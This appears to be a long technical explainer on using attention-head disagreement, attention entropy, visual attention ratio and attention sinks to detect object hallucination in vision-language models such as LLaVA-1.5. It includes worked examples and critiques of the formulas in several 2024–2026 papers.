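# Attention-head disagreement and attention collapse as signals of hallucination in transformer models

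## Attention heads, hallucination and the idea that links them

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the network gathers information from earlier tokens through attention heads, small units that work in parallel and that each set how much every earlier token contributes. Hallucination is output that the input or the facts do not support. Since 2024, several research groups have reported a link between hallucination and the behavior of attention heads. When a model describing a picture names an object that is not in it, the heads seem to focus on different places from one another, or on places unrelated to the word. If the link is real, anyone with access to a model's internals could detect a possible hallucination in the attention pattern while the model is still writing,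 and might even correct the error there.

Most of the evidence comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text, because researchers can overlay a head's attention on the image and see where it falls. The method needs the raw attention weights, so researchers use open models, most often LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model with about seven billion parameters. Newer open models hallucinate less, but still often. *SAKED* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of LLaVA-1.5's detailed captions mentioned at least one object that was not in the image, compared with 40% of Qwen2.5-VL's and 32% of InternVL3's.

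### Absent objects and false statements

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses "object hallucination" for a description that contains objects inconsistent with the image or absent from it. It excludes mistakes about the number, attributes or position of objects that are present. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides object hallucinations into two types. "Intrinsic" ones are objects that are incorrect or definitely not in the picture. "Extrinsic" ones are objects whose presence cannot be confirmed or ruled out from the picture, such as a driver behind a bus's tinted windscreen. The common caption test does not make this distinction and counts any listed object missing from the annotations as a hallucination.

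A false statement in text, such as the wrong year for a battle, has to be checked against the world, or a source document if the prompt includes one, rather than against an image. The unit of judgement often differs too. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026), which deals only with text, classifies whole answers as correct or incorrect, while the image studies classify single words. And when a model recalls a fact from training, no region of the input holds the right answer, so it is unclear what "attending to the wrong place" would mean. Results from image studies therefore need to be tested separately on text before anyone assumes they apply there.

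### One attention step

Inside the network each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the layers keep updating. A head multiplies hidden states by three learned matrices. From the current token it gets a query $q$, and from every token so far a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Leaving aside how the model encodes word order, the rest takes three lines:

$$s_i=\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad o=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

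Here $s_i$ is the attention logit, a raw score for how well token $i$'s key matches the query, and $d$ is the dimension of the query vector. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns the scores into attention weights $a_i$. The output $o$ is the weighted average of the values. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output is mostly the first token's value.

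Only differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the weights unchanged. The weights also always sum to one, so a head must distribute the full weight even when nothing in the input is relevant. *SAGE* (2026) says this is why the first tokens of a sequence, which stay visible at every step, receive surplus attention. Such tokens are called attention sinks. *See What You Are Told* (2025) lists full stops, commas and line breaks among the textual sinks and extends the idea to image patches.

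### From one head to 1,024

LLaVA-1.5-7B takes an image of 336 × 336 pixels. As *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes, its vision encoder turns the image into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 image tokens, each representing a square of 14 × 14 pixels. A small network then converts these tokens into the format of the language model, Vicuna-7B, which processes them in one sequence with the prompt and the text it has generated so far.

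Vicuna-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads in each, according to *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026). The heads in a layer all receive the same hidden states but have their own matrices, so their queries and keys differ. The layer combines their outputs, runs the result through a further network, and passes the updated states to the next layer. For every token it generates, the model therefore produces 1,024 attention maps over the image, or 589,824 separate weights on image tokens. Summarising the model's attention in a single number requires choosing which layers and heads to keep and how to average them.

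A language model predicts the next token from the last position already in the sequence, so the attention map "for the word *bus*" is the one computed when the model is about to choose "bus".

A layer number or threshold that works for LLaVA-1.5-7B does not necessarily work for models with different dimensions. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 40 layers of 40 heads, according to *ViCA* (2026), and MiniGPT-4, which is also commonly tested, represents an image with only 32 tokens.

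### "Bus" and "people"

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe a street picture in detail. The caption correctly mentioned a bus and a car, but it also mentioned people and a fire hydrant that were not in the picture. The researchers then mapped the attention of individual heads in the middle layers for the words "bus" and "people". For "bus", the heads attended to different local details within the bus. For "people", they attended to objects that differed from one head to the next. Li, Kong and colleagues use the same pair of words in *SAKED* and add that, across the heads of one layer, the maps for "bus" are concentrated while those for "people" are diffuse.

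Jiang and colleagues suggest that information from several objects gets mixed into the hidden state, and later layers then interpret the mixture as something that is not there. This is plausible, but comparing "bus" with "people" is a poor test of it. A bus is one large object in one place, while people on a street would be several small ones in several places, so a scattered attention map might be normal for "people" even when the picture is full of them. The word may also have come from patterns learned in training. Li, Du and colleagues found that roughly half of the objects that four early models hallucinated were among the ten most common in the COCO image collection, and that objects that often appear together with something in the picture were especially likely to be hallucinated. In that case, the heads' attention would scatter because the picture contains no people to attend to,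 and the scatter would be a symptom of the hallucination rather than its cause.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) compared real and hallucinated object words in layers 20 to 27 of a 32-layer model and did not find this contrast. Attention focused on specific regions for both kinds of word, and the amount was about the same. Jiang and colleagues had looked at layers 5 to 18, which may explain part of the conflict.

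### Disagreement, spread and misplacement

The "bus" example contains three claims: the heads differ from one another, attention spreads out, and attention goes to the wrong place. Papers often treat these as one claim. Some invented cases, each with 32 heads attending to a picture of a bus, show how the claims differ.

| Invented case | Heads differ? | Attention spreads? | Wrong place? |
|---|---|---|---|
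| Every head spreads evenly over all 576 patches | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Each head fixes on a different part of the bus | Yes | No | No |
| Every head fixes on the same patch of empty sky | No | No | Yes |

The middle row is close to what Jiang and colleagues describe for the correct word. Heads differ even when the model is working correctly. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) indicates that, across several models, relatively few heads carry most of the interaction between text and image. So the claim about disagreement has to be that heads differ *more than usual*, and testing it requires a baseline for the model and layer in question.

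Spread is just as easy to confuse with disagreement. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, report a second example, in which the maps for a real "computer" are sharp and those for a hallucinated "potted plant" are dispersed. They measure spread on the average of all the heads' maps. Average the heads in the table's middle row and the result covers the whole bus, although no single head spreads at all. A high reading on an averaged map may therefore come from disagreement, from spread within heads, or from both. (They do also measure divergence between heads, separately, but their text treats the two as one phenomenon, "attention distraction".)

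*Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) gives an example of misplaced attention. In heads dominated by sinks, the ten most attended image tokens all lay in meaningless background, and the token that mattered for the question got a tenth as much attention as they did. A low measure of spread would be misleadingly reassuring here. But sinks draw attention weight whatever the model is writing, so attention to the background does not by itself prove an error.

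### What "collapse" has meant

In this literature, the word "collapse" is associated with opposite patterns of attention. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a collapse in the signal-to-noise ratio of the hidden states, which causes attention to spread out. According to its argument from the equations, if noise swamps the signal in the hidden states, the logits lose their variation, the softmax output approaches a uniform distribution, and the head covers the whole image instead of the object. The later parts of the network then rely on language habits.

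*SADI* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies "collapse" to attention itself, with nearly the opposite meaning. In its "fragmented attention collapse", a minority of heads give high scores to irrelevant background while most heads in the layer stay on the object. The figure that illustrates this is, according to its caption, a schematic and not a measurement. *RAVE* (2026) likewise uses the term for outlier tokens, from text or image, that take a disproportionate share of attention. *Seeing Far and Clearly* (2025) combines both patterns. It defines attention collapse as certain tokens receiving weights far above what they contribute, and adds that the model's focus then "diffuses" across irrelevant tokens.

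*Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2023) uses "collapse" in an older, unrelated sense, for a training failure in which attention becomes far too concentrated and the training loss oscillates or diverges. Multiplying the attention logits of an image classifier by ten early in training drove the entropy (the usual measure of spread) close to zero and destabilised the run. The same change later in training did less harm. The paper distinguishes entropy collapse from "rank collapse", in which all tokens end up with the same representation. Neither term refers to hallucination in a trained model, and entropy collapse is the opposite of the spreading described in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits*. The word "collapse" is therefore informative only when it is clear whether attention spreads out or concentrates on irrelevant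 tokens.

### CHAIR, POPE and AUROC

To link attention to hallucination, researchers need to know which words are wrong. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, devised the standard caption test, CHAIR:

$$\text{CHAIR-I}=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR-S}=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

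Lower CHAIR-I and CHAIR-S scores are better. In one example, a captioning model wrote that a woman was talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. One of the three objects is wrong, so CHAIR-I is 0.33, and since the only caption contains an error, CHAIR-S is 1.00.

The test scores only 80 kinds of object from COCO. A synonym list maps "player" to "person", and special handling keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if either the image's outline labels or its human-written captions include it, because each source misses some objects.

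CHAIR scores tend to get worse as captions get longer, which is a serious problem for judging corrections. Li, Du and colleagues gave the original LLaVA two prompts with nearly the same meaning, one for a "short caption" and one for a "brief description". Average caption length rose from 64 with the first prompt to 91 with the second, and CHAIR-S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. A longer caption has more chances to contain an error, so a method that only shortens a model's captions will appear to reduce hallucination.

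They proposed POPE in response. It consists of yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", six for each of 500 images, half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from those that most often appear with the objects in the picture (the "adversarial" setting, usually the hardest). The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that always answers "yes", as the early model MultiModal-GPT did, has precision 0.5 and recall 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. An F1 of 0.70 is therefore only slightly better than answering "yes" every time without looking at the image.

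POPE and CHAIR also test the model in different situations, POPE when it answers a question about a named object and CHAIR when it mentions an object unprompted. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) found that the relation between image attention and hallucination changes direction between POPE questions and COCO captions. A result on one test is therefore weak evidence about the other.

AUROC measures the performance of a hallucination detector, not of the model it monitors. The detector gives each token a suspicion score, and AUROC is the chance that a random hallucinated token scores higher than a random grounded one. Suppose two hallucinated tokens score 0.9 and 0.4, and three grounded ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below that means the signal is informative but the detector's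 scores are reversed. AUROC does not depend on how common hallucinations are. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it also means that users cannot work out from AUROC alone how many false alarms they would get at a given threshold.

### From observation to use

The first step in using attention against hallucination is to choose what to measure, distinguishing disagreement between heads from spread-out or misplaced attention. The next is to test whether the measure tracks errors across thousands of words, using fair comparisons that don't, for example, pit a bus against a crowd. If it does, it can be used to build a detector, which can then be tested on images and models that weren't used to design it. Correction goes further by changing the logits or weights while the model writes. The last step is to check why a correction worked, since the CHAIR score may fall because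 the heads now converge on the right object or because the captions got shorter.

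## Measuring how far heads disagree

To test whether a layer's heads differ more for hallucinated words than for grounded ones, researchers need a way to measure the difference. Three papers from 2026 use different methods. Li, Liu and colleagues compare each head with the average head; Li, Kong and colleagues compare heads in pairs; and Xu and colleagues measure how much the heads' scores vary at each patch. All three measures take little compute, but factors other than disagreement also affect them, and seemingly minor choices can change the result.

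### Three formulas

Li, Liu and colleagues start with the attention weights that each head gives to the image tokens. They divide a head's weights by their sum, so that head $h$ has a distribution $p_h$ that adds up to one over the image. They then average these distributions to get $\bar p$, and define disagreement as the mean Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the heads from that average:

$$D=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_h(i)\,\log\frac{p_h(i)}{\bar p(i)}$$

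Here $H$ is the number of heads and $n$ is the number of image tokens. $D$ is zero when all the maps are the same, and it grows when heads put weight on patches that get little weight from the other heads.

*SAKED*, the paper by Li, Kong and colleagues, selects the $K$ highest-scoring heads in a layer and measures the overlap of each pair. Its measure, SoftIoU, is a version of "intersection over union", the usual measure of overlap between two regions. For heads $s$ and $k$ with image weights $a_s$ and $a_k$, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

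$$\text{SoftIoU}(s,k)=\frac{\sum_i \min\big(a_s(i),a_k(i)\big)}{\sum_i \max\big(a_s(i),a_k(i)\big)}$$

Identical maps give 1, and maps with no patch in common give 0. This scale runs opposite to $D$, which is high when the maps disagree.

*SADI*, by Xu and colleagues, works with the attention logits $s_h(i)$. At each patch it takes their absolute values and computes the standard deviation across heads:

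$$S_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(|s_h(i)|-\mu_i\big)^2}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the heads' mean absolute logit at patch $i$. The result is a map with one value per patch, because the paper's correction acts on individual patches and needs to know where in the picture the heads differ.

### Four heads and four patches

Suppose a layer has four heads and the image has four patches. The table compares three cases, with entropies and $D$ in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

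| Case | Entropy of the average map | Average entropy of the heads | Disagreement $D$ | SoftIoU of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared peak: all heads put 0.7 on the same patch and 0.1 on each of the others | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate peaks: each head puts 0.7 on a different patch and 0.1 on each of the others | 1.39 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Uniform: all heads put 0.25 on every patch | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 1 |

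If two heads peak at different patches, adding up the smaller of their two weights at each of the four patches gives 0.4, and adding up the larger gives 1.6, so their SoftIoU is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25.

In each row, $D$ is the difference between the two entropies. This is always true, as splitting the logarithm in the definition shows. Writing $E(p)=-\sum_i p(i)\log p(i)$ for entropy,

$$D=-\sum_i\Big[\frac1H\sum_h p_h(i)\Big]\log\bar p(i)+\frac1H\sum_h\sum_i p_h(i)\log p_h(i)=E(\bar p)-\frac1H\sum_h E(p_h)$$

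because the expression in square brackets is $\bar p(i)$. The entropy of the average map is therefore the sum of two things: how widely the individual heads spread their attention, and how far they disagree. With separate peaks the 1.39 consists of 0.94 from spread and 0.45 from disagreement. With uniform heads all of it is spread.

The average map alone does not distinguish these two cases, so the higher entropy that Li, Liu and colleagues report for hallucinated words does not show that the heads disagree. Their separate analysis of $D$ addresses disagreement more directly.

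The distinction also matters because researchers have made opposite predictions about how disagreement changes when a model hallucinates. In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) try to detect answers and summaries that contradict a source text. One of their measures is the cosine similarity between the heads of a layer, which would be 1 for a shared peak or uniform heads and 0.31 for separate peaks. They expect heads to become *more* alike when a model writes something unreliable, because it has no clear point of focus. They would therefore expect a hallucinating model to resemble the uniform row of the table, whereas Li, Liu and colleagues would expect it to resemble the row with separate peaks. The entropy of the average map would be high in both cases, so it could not show which prediction is right.

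$D$ and SoftIoU have a blind spot of their own, since both give a shared peak and uniform heads the same score. Neither can show whether the heads agree on the right object, on an empty patch of sky or on nothing in particular. (*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* also uses KL divergence, but from a uniform distribution, which measures how concentrated each head is and gives shared and separate peaks the same score.)

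The formulas also ignore the distance between patches. If two heads each put all their weight on a different patch, SoftIoU is 0 and $D$ is 0.69 whether the patches are next to each other or in opposite corners of the picture. Heads that attend to different details of the same bus, as in the "bus" example, may therefore score as badly as heads that attend to unrelated objects. Merging the 24 × 24 grid into larger squares before comparing heads would reduce this problem, but it would also blur small objects.

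A few heads that differ from the rest also have little effect on an average. If 31 of 32 heads put all their weight on one patch and the last puts all of its weight on another, $D$ is 0.14. An even split between the two patches gives 0.69, and the maximum, when every head attends only to its own patch, is 3.47. The "fragmented attention collapse" that Xu and colleagues describe, in which a minority of heads attend to the background, might therefore barely raise $D$. They also point out that in a crowded scene the minority may be right, because it has picked up a secondary object that the other heads missed.

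### Selecting and averaging heads in SAKED

*SAKED* scores each of the 32 heads by adding the maximum of its attention map to the map's entropy, then compares only the heads with the highest scores. Entropy goes up when attention spreads out, so adding it raises the scores of heads with less concentrated attention, although Li, Kong and colleagues say the score reflects how strong and concentrated a head's attention is.

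With 576 patches, entropy also outweighs the maximum. A head that spreads its image attention evenly has a maximum of 0.002 and an entropy of 6.36, for a total score of 6.36. A head that puts 0.7 on one patch and spreads the rest evenly has a maximum of 0.7 and an entropy of 2.52, for a total of 3.22. The formula as printed therefore ranks the unfocused head higher. Since evenly spread heads overlap almost perfectly, a layer could get a high stability score because its selected heads are all equally unfocused. The printed plus sign may be a mistake, and the experiments may have subtracted the entropy. Anyone who reuses the measure would need to check which version they are running.

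A smaller problem is that the formula sums SoftIoU over the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs of heads but divides by $K(K-1)$, so the score can never exceed 0.5, even if all the heads are identical. This doesn't affect comparisons between layers on this score alone, but it matters when *SAKED* adds the score to two others, for stability across layers and across neighbouring tokens, which can both reach 1. The paper gives all three a weight of 1, but agreement between heads effectively counts half as much as it would with a true average.

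### Weights or logits

$D$ and SoftIoU use attention weights, so adding a constant to all of a head's logits does not change either measure. *SADI* uses absolute logits, so the same constant can change its measure completely.

Suppose one head gives three tokens logits of 2, 1 and 0, and another gives them −3, −4 and −5. Both heads have the same attention weights, so they agree perfectly. But the absolute logits are 2, 1 and 0 for the first head and 3, 4 and 5 for the second. The standard deviations for each token across the two heads are 0.71, 2.12 and 3.54, so the measured disagreement is greatest for the token that both heads attend to least. Taking absolute values also reverses the second head's ranking of the tokens.

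Constants like this can easily arise in real models. A logit is the product of a query and a key, so if all of a head's keys share a component, that component adds the same amount to every logit (leaving aside how the model encodes position). This amount will usually differ between heads, and how badly it distorts *SADI*'s map depends on how large the differences are in practice. Xu and colleagues call the absolute value an empirical choice and say it does not imply that the sign is irrelevant. Still, a logit far below the others means that the head gives a patch very little attention, and if that logit is strongly negative, the formula treats it as a strong response. Subtracting each head's mean logit and keeping the signs would avoid both problems.

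*SADI* then rescales the standard deviations so that the lowest value in the image becomes 0 and the highest becomes almost exactly 1. In the four-patch example, logits of 1.95 at the peak and 0 elsewhere produce the weights of 0.7 and 0.1. When each head peaks at a different patch, the standard deviation is 0.97 at every patch. Rescaling turns these equal values into 0, the same result as when the heads agree completely. Such symmetry is unlikely with 576 patches, but even without it, the patch where the heads disagree most ends up near 1 whether they differ a lot or hardly at all. The rescaled map can therefore show where in a picture the heads disagree most, but not whether they disagree more about "people" than about "bus".

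Li, Liu and colleagues also switch to absolute logits when correcting disagreement after measuring it. So even if their correction reduces hallucination, that is only indirect evidence about $D$.

### How much attention goes to the image

Heads differ in how they divide their attention between image and text, and in how they distribute it within the image. Li, Liu and colleagues renormalise attention over the image when computing $D$, which removes differences in the total amount each head gives the image. A head that gives the image 1% of its attention therefore counts as much as one that gives it 60%, although the first head's distribution over patches probably has little effect on the layer's output.

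Matys and colleagues object that simple normalising discards information about the size of the weights. For the measures that need a full distribution, they leave the weights on the source text unchanged and add one entry containing all the attention that went elsewhere. The same method would work for images, but $D$ would then also depend on how much attention each head gives the image, not only on how the head distributes it within the image. If two heads distribute their image attention in identical proportions, but one gives the image 1% of its total attention and the other 60%, $D$ is 0 with renormalised weights and 0.25 with the extra entry, which is more than half the value for the four heads with separate peaks.

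*SAKED*'s formula for SoftIoU does not renormalise the attention weights. On the raw weights, this pair of heads would have a SoftIoU of 0.01 divided by 0.60, or about 0.02, nearly as low as for heads that have no patch in common. A study of *where* heads attend should therefore renormalise the weights, then drop or down-weight the heads that barely attend to the image.

The result also depends on whether the heads are renormalised before averaging. For their entropy measure, Li, Liu and colleagues average the raw weights, so the heads that attend most to the image dominate the average map, and the entropy varies with the total amount of image attention. For $D$ they renormalise each head before averaging, so all heads count equally. The identity between $D$ and the two entropies holds only if all three come from the same renormalised maps, so subtracting the paper's $D$ from its entropy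 would not give the average spread of the heads.

### Which heads and which layers

The three papers also measure different parts of the model. Li, Liu and colleagues average $D$ over all layers, while *SADI* uses layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and *SAKED* uses layers 26 to 30. Both *SADI* and *SAKED* use the layers where their corrections worked best, which may not be the layers where disagreement is most informative about hallucination. The best layers for *SAKED* also varied between models: 22 to 26 in InstructBLIP, 18 to 22 in InternVL3 and 16 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL.

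*SAKED* uses its score to compare layers for the same token. In the paper's example, overlap between heads was high in layers 27 and 28, where the model's top candidates for the next word were more accurate, and lowest in the final layer, which produced a hallucinated word. One example doesn't establish a pattern, and the final layer might have low overlap for correct words too. Testing this would require comparing the same layer across many hallucinated and grounded words.

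Any single number for a layer also discards which head produced which map. If two heads swapped maps, $D$ would stay the same, even though one might normally attend to objects and the other to punctuation. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* suggests that this loses useful information. It tested six attention features separately for each head, including how much the head attends to the image and how evenly it spreads that attention. None of the features had the same relation to hallucination across all heads, models, tasks and layers, and the paper concludes that the useful information lies in the pattern across individual heads. It did not test $D$, but its results are a reason to save every head's map before calculating a summary, so that a detector can also measure how far each head has departed from its own usual behaviour.

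### What to do with attention sinks

None of the three formulas removes attention sinks, which can make heads look as if they agree. In the example with separate peaks, adding a fifth patch that receives half of every head's image attention lowers $D$ from 0.45 to 0.22 and raises SoftIoU from 0.25 to 0.54, even though the heads still disagree just as much about the original four patches. If the share that goes to the sink varies from head to head, the sink can instead add disagreement unrelated to the word.

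*See What You Are Told* provides a test for finding sink tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, their hidden states have extreme values in dimensions 1415 and 2533. The test divides the absolute value in each of these dimensions by the root mean square of the whole hidden state, and counts the token as a sink if the larger result is at least 20. Removing these tokens did not significantly affect the quality of the model's answers, so leaving them out of a disagreement measure should lose little information. The remaining attention weights then need renormalising.

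The filter has to identify sinks in the language model, because a list from the vision encoder would remove the wrong tokens. Vision encoders have their own sink-like tokens, but *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the language model makes little use of them. The language model's sinks are different image tokens, which begin to act as sinks only after layer 2. They are nearly the same from one picture to the next, with a similarity above 0.95 before they enter the first layer. The two dimensions used to identify these sinks come from the underlying language model, Llama 2, so a model with a different base needs its own list of dimensions.

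Whichever method researchers choose, reporting $D$ both with and without sinks would show how much of the apparent agreement comes from them.

### Before or after the word

Matys and colleagues point out that the map from the step at which the model is about to choose a word is the same whichever word it then picks. If "people" and "car" are both likely and the model picks between them at random, $D$ will be identical for the hallucinated word and the correct one. They therefore suggest using the map from the next step instead, when the chosen word is part of the input and can influence attention.

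The earlier map shows which parts of the image were available to the decision, which is the information that explaining the cause of hallucination requires. Unlike the earlier map, the later one can reflect the actual word, but it also reflects the prediction of the next word, and it comes too late to prevent the error unless the model backtracks. Results from the two steps should not go into the same comparison.

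### Removing the image

He, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence*, introduce a measure with a similar name but a different purpose. Vision-aware head divergence (VHD) compares a head with itself, with and without the image. The model processes the image, the prompt and the caption so far, and then processes the same text again with the image removed. For head $h$ in layer $l$, VHD is the Euclidean distance between the two outputs:

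$$\text{VHD}_{l,h}=\big\lVert o_{l,h}(\text{image and text})-o_{l,h}(\text{text only})\big\rVert$$

Just before LLaVA-1.5 wrote the first token of a description, a few heads had high values and most hardly changed. He and colleagues score each token by summing the highest $k$ values in each layer, then adding the sums across layers. On 500 images from the CHAIR test, hallucinated object words generally had lower scores than correct ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was relying on language patterns and would have written much the same thing without the image.

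$D$ depends only on where heads attend, while VHD also depends on the values they collect, so one can easily be high when the other is low. If all heads attend to the same part of a bus and pass on information from it, $D$ is zero but VHD may be high. $D$ is high when the heads attend to different bits of background, but VHD may be low if those bits contribute almost nothing.

A head can have a high VHD without using the image well. He and colleagues found that some heads had high values because their output grew sharply when the image was removed. They therefore set a head's VHD to zero if both the VHD and the squared size of its text-only output are more than one standard deviation above the layer's average. VHD also isn't adjusted for the normal size of a head's output, so layers with large outputs can dominate the total.

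A word's position in the caption can also affect VHD. The text-only run still includes everything the model has written so far, much of it written with access to the image. By the end of a long caption about a street, that text may be enough to predict "car" without the picture, so VHD could be low even when the picture shows a car. Li, Liu and colleagues found that hallucinated words tend to come late in a description, so a fair test of VHD has to compare hallucinated and correct words at similar positions.

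## Measuring spread, fading and drift onto irrelevant regions

Attention to the image can vary in its amount, its spread, and whether it lands on anything useful. Comparing heads does not show any of these properties. Because they can change independently, each needs its own measure, which researchers can track across the caption and the layers.

### Amount, spread and place

The visual attention ratio (VAR) measures the amount. It is the total weight that a head gives to the $n$ image tokens, and runs from 0 to 1:

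$$\text{VAR}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i$$

Entropy measures the spread. As in the previous section, $E=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where the shares $p_i$ are the image weights divided by VAR. $E$ is 0 when one patch gets all the image attention, and 6.36 when LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches get equal shares. Some papers skip the division and apply the formula to the raw weights, which mixes spread with amount:

$$-\sum_i a_i\log a_i=\text{VAR}\cdot(E-\log\text{VAR})$$

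Suppose a dog covers 20 of the 576 patches in a picture, and six background patches attract attention no matter what the model is writing. The table gives the measurements for one head in five invented cases.

| Where the head's image attention goes | VAR | $E$ | Entropy of raw weights | Share on the six background patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the dog | 0.40 | 3.00 | 1.56 | 0 |
| Evenly over the dog, but faded | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.53 | 0 |
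| Evenly over the whole picture | 0.40 | 6.36 | 2.91 | 0.01 |
| Only to the six background patches | 0.40 | 1.79 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Evenly over a cat of the same size | 0.40 | 3.00 | 1.56 | 0 |

VAR detects only fading. $E$ rises when attention spreads out but falls when it concentrates on the background, so collapse onto the background looks like better focus than normal. When $E$ is computed on the raw weights, fading also looks like better focus. No column distinguishes the dog from the cat, because that would require the object's location. A hallucinated object has no location, so a measure of "attention on the right region" would count every hallucinated word as a miss by definition.

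### Less attention to the image

Jiang and colleagues introduced VAR and applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 2,000 COCO images. The descriptions contained 4,397 grounded and 1,842 hallucinated object words. For grounded words, VAR was high throughout layers 5 to 26. They examined those layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate hidden state to find the most likely word. The words for image tokens were mostly unrelated to the image patches in layers 5 to 18 but matched them in layers 19 to 26. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the earlier layers move visual information to the word the model is generating and the later layers interpret it.

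Their summary score, SVAR, covers the earlier stage. It averages VAR over the $H$ heads of each layer and adds up the layers:

$$\text{SVAR}_{5\text{–}18}=\frac1H\sum_{l=5}^{18}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{VAR}_{l,h}$$

With 14 layers, the score could range from 0 to 14. Grounded words scored significantly higher than hallucinated ones in both the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, but the two groups' scores overlap, so SVAR is only a moderately good detector. The choice of layers may matter, since the comparison of layers 20 to 27 described earlier found about equal attention for real and hallucinated objects.

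Newer models show a gap in the same direction. According to *AdaIAT* (2026), real objects drew roughly one to two times as much image attention as hallucinated ones in LLaVA-1.5-13B, Janus-Pro-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The gap in attention to text tokens was larger, typically two to three times. This is awkward for the common explanation that a hallucinating model neglects the picture in favour of its own text. A head's weights add up to one, so if grounded words come with more attention to both image and text, something else must get less, perhaps a sink at the start of the sequence. (If the averages are per token, part of the text gap may arise because hallucinated words come later, when there is more text to average over.)

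SVAR also counts attention to irrelevant background patches as visual attention, and averaging over all heads could hide a sharp fall in the few that matter.

### Higher entropy

Li, Liu and colleagues found higher entropy for hallucinated words in LLaVA-1.5-7B (p < 0.01), but they used raw weights, which probably made the gap look smaller. Entropy on raw weights falls when the image gets less attention, and hallucinated words tend to have low VAR, so the higher entropy must come from wider spread in the averaged map, whether from spread within heads or disagreement between them.

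The distributions also differed in shape, with a single peak for grounded words and two peaks and a long tail for hallucinated words. Hallucinations may therefore be a mixture, some with unusually wide attention and others with fairly ordinary attention, and entropy would miss the second group.

*Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction method called D-LEAF, which uses another version of entropy. The method takes the highest weight that any head in the layer gives each image token, then calculates the entropy of the resulting map. This makes the measure very sensitive to stray heads. In the earlier example of 31 heads on one patch and a single head on another, the average map has an entropy of 0.14. The map of maximums gives both patches equal shares, so its entropy is 0.69, the same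 as if the heads had split evenly.

On 500 COCO images, MiniGPT-4 had higher entropy by this measure when it wrote hallucinated words (p < 0.001), and the researchers repeated the analysis on another model, Shikra. The p-value deserves some caution because it comes from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is for paired observations, and the paper describes the two groups of words as independent. The choice of model is a bigger problem. MiniGPT-4's 32 image tokens come from a querying network, and each token can combine information from the whole image, so attention spread over many tokens is not necessarily spread over many parts of the image.

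Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *DICA*, do rescale the weights before calculating entropy. In LLaVA-1.5 they found that $E$ generally falls through the layers, as attention narrows from the whole scene to the part that matters for the question. They treat a sudden rise as drift and flag it when $E$ passes 80% of its range. Attention can also stay in place while the model makes little use of the image. To detect this, they measure the KL divergence between the model's word probabilities with and without the image. A low value means that the image hardly affects the prediction. The paper presents both measures as diagnostic indicators, not causal explanations.

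Low entropy does not prove that a word is grounded. In *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025), LLaVA-1.5 described a picture of a fruit stand and reported apples and oranges that were not there. Removing just three image tokens eliminated both, and the new description mentioned kiwis, which were in the picture. A head focused on those three tokens would have had very low entropy.

### Fading over a long caption

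Li, Liu and colleagues also averaged VAR over all layers for each word of long descriptions. This average fell as the text got longer in every model they tested. Hallucinated words, which tend to come late, clustered at low VAR. The 30% of words with the lowest VAR included markedly more hallucinations than the rest.

Some of this fading happens simply because the text gets longer. Suppose every token has the same logit, and the input has 576 image tokens and 60 prompt tokens. The image then gets 91% of the attention. After the model has written 100 more tokens, the image's share is 78%, although no logit has changed. With MiniGPT-4's 32 image tokens, the share would fall from 35% to 17%. Real logits are far from equal, but added text still takes a share of the same fixed total.

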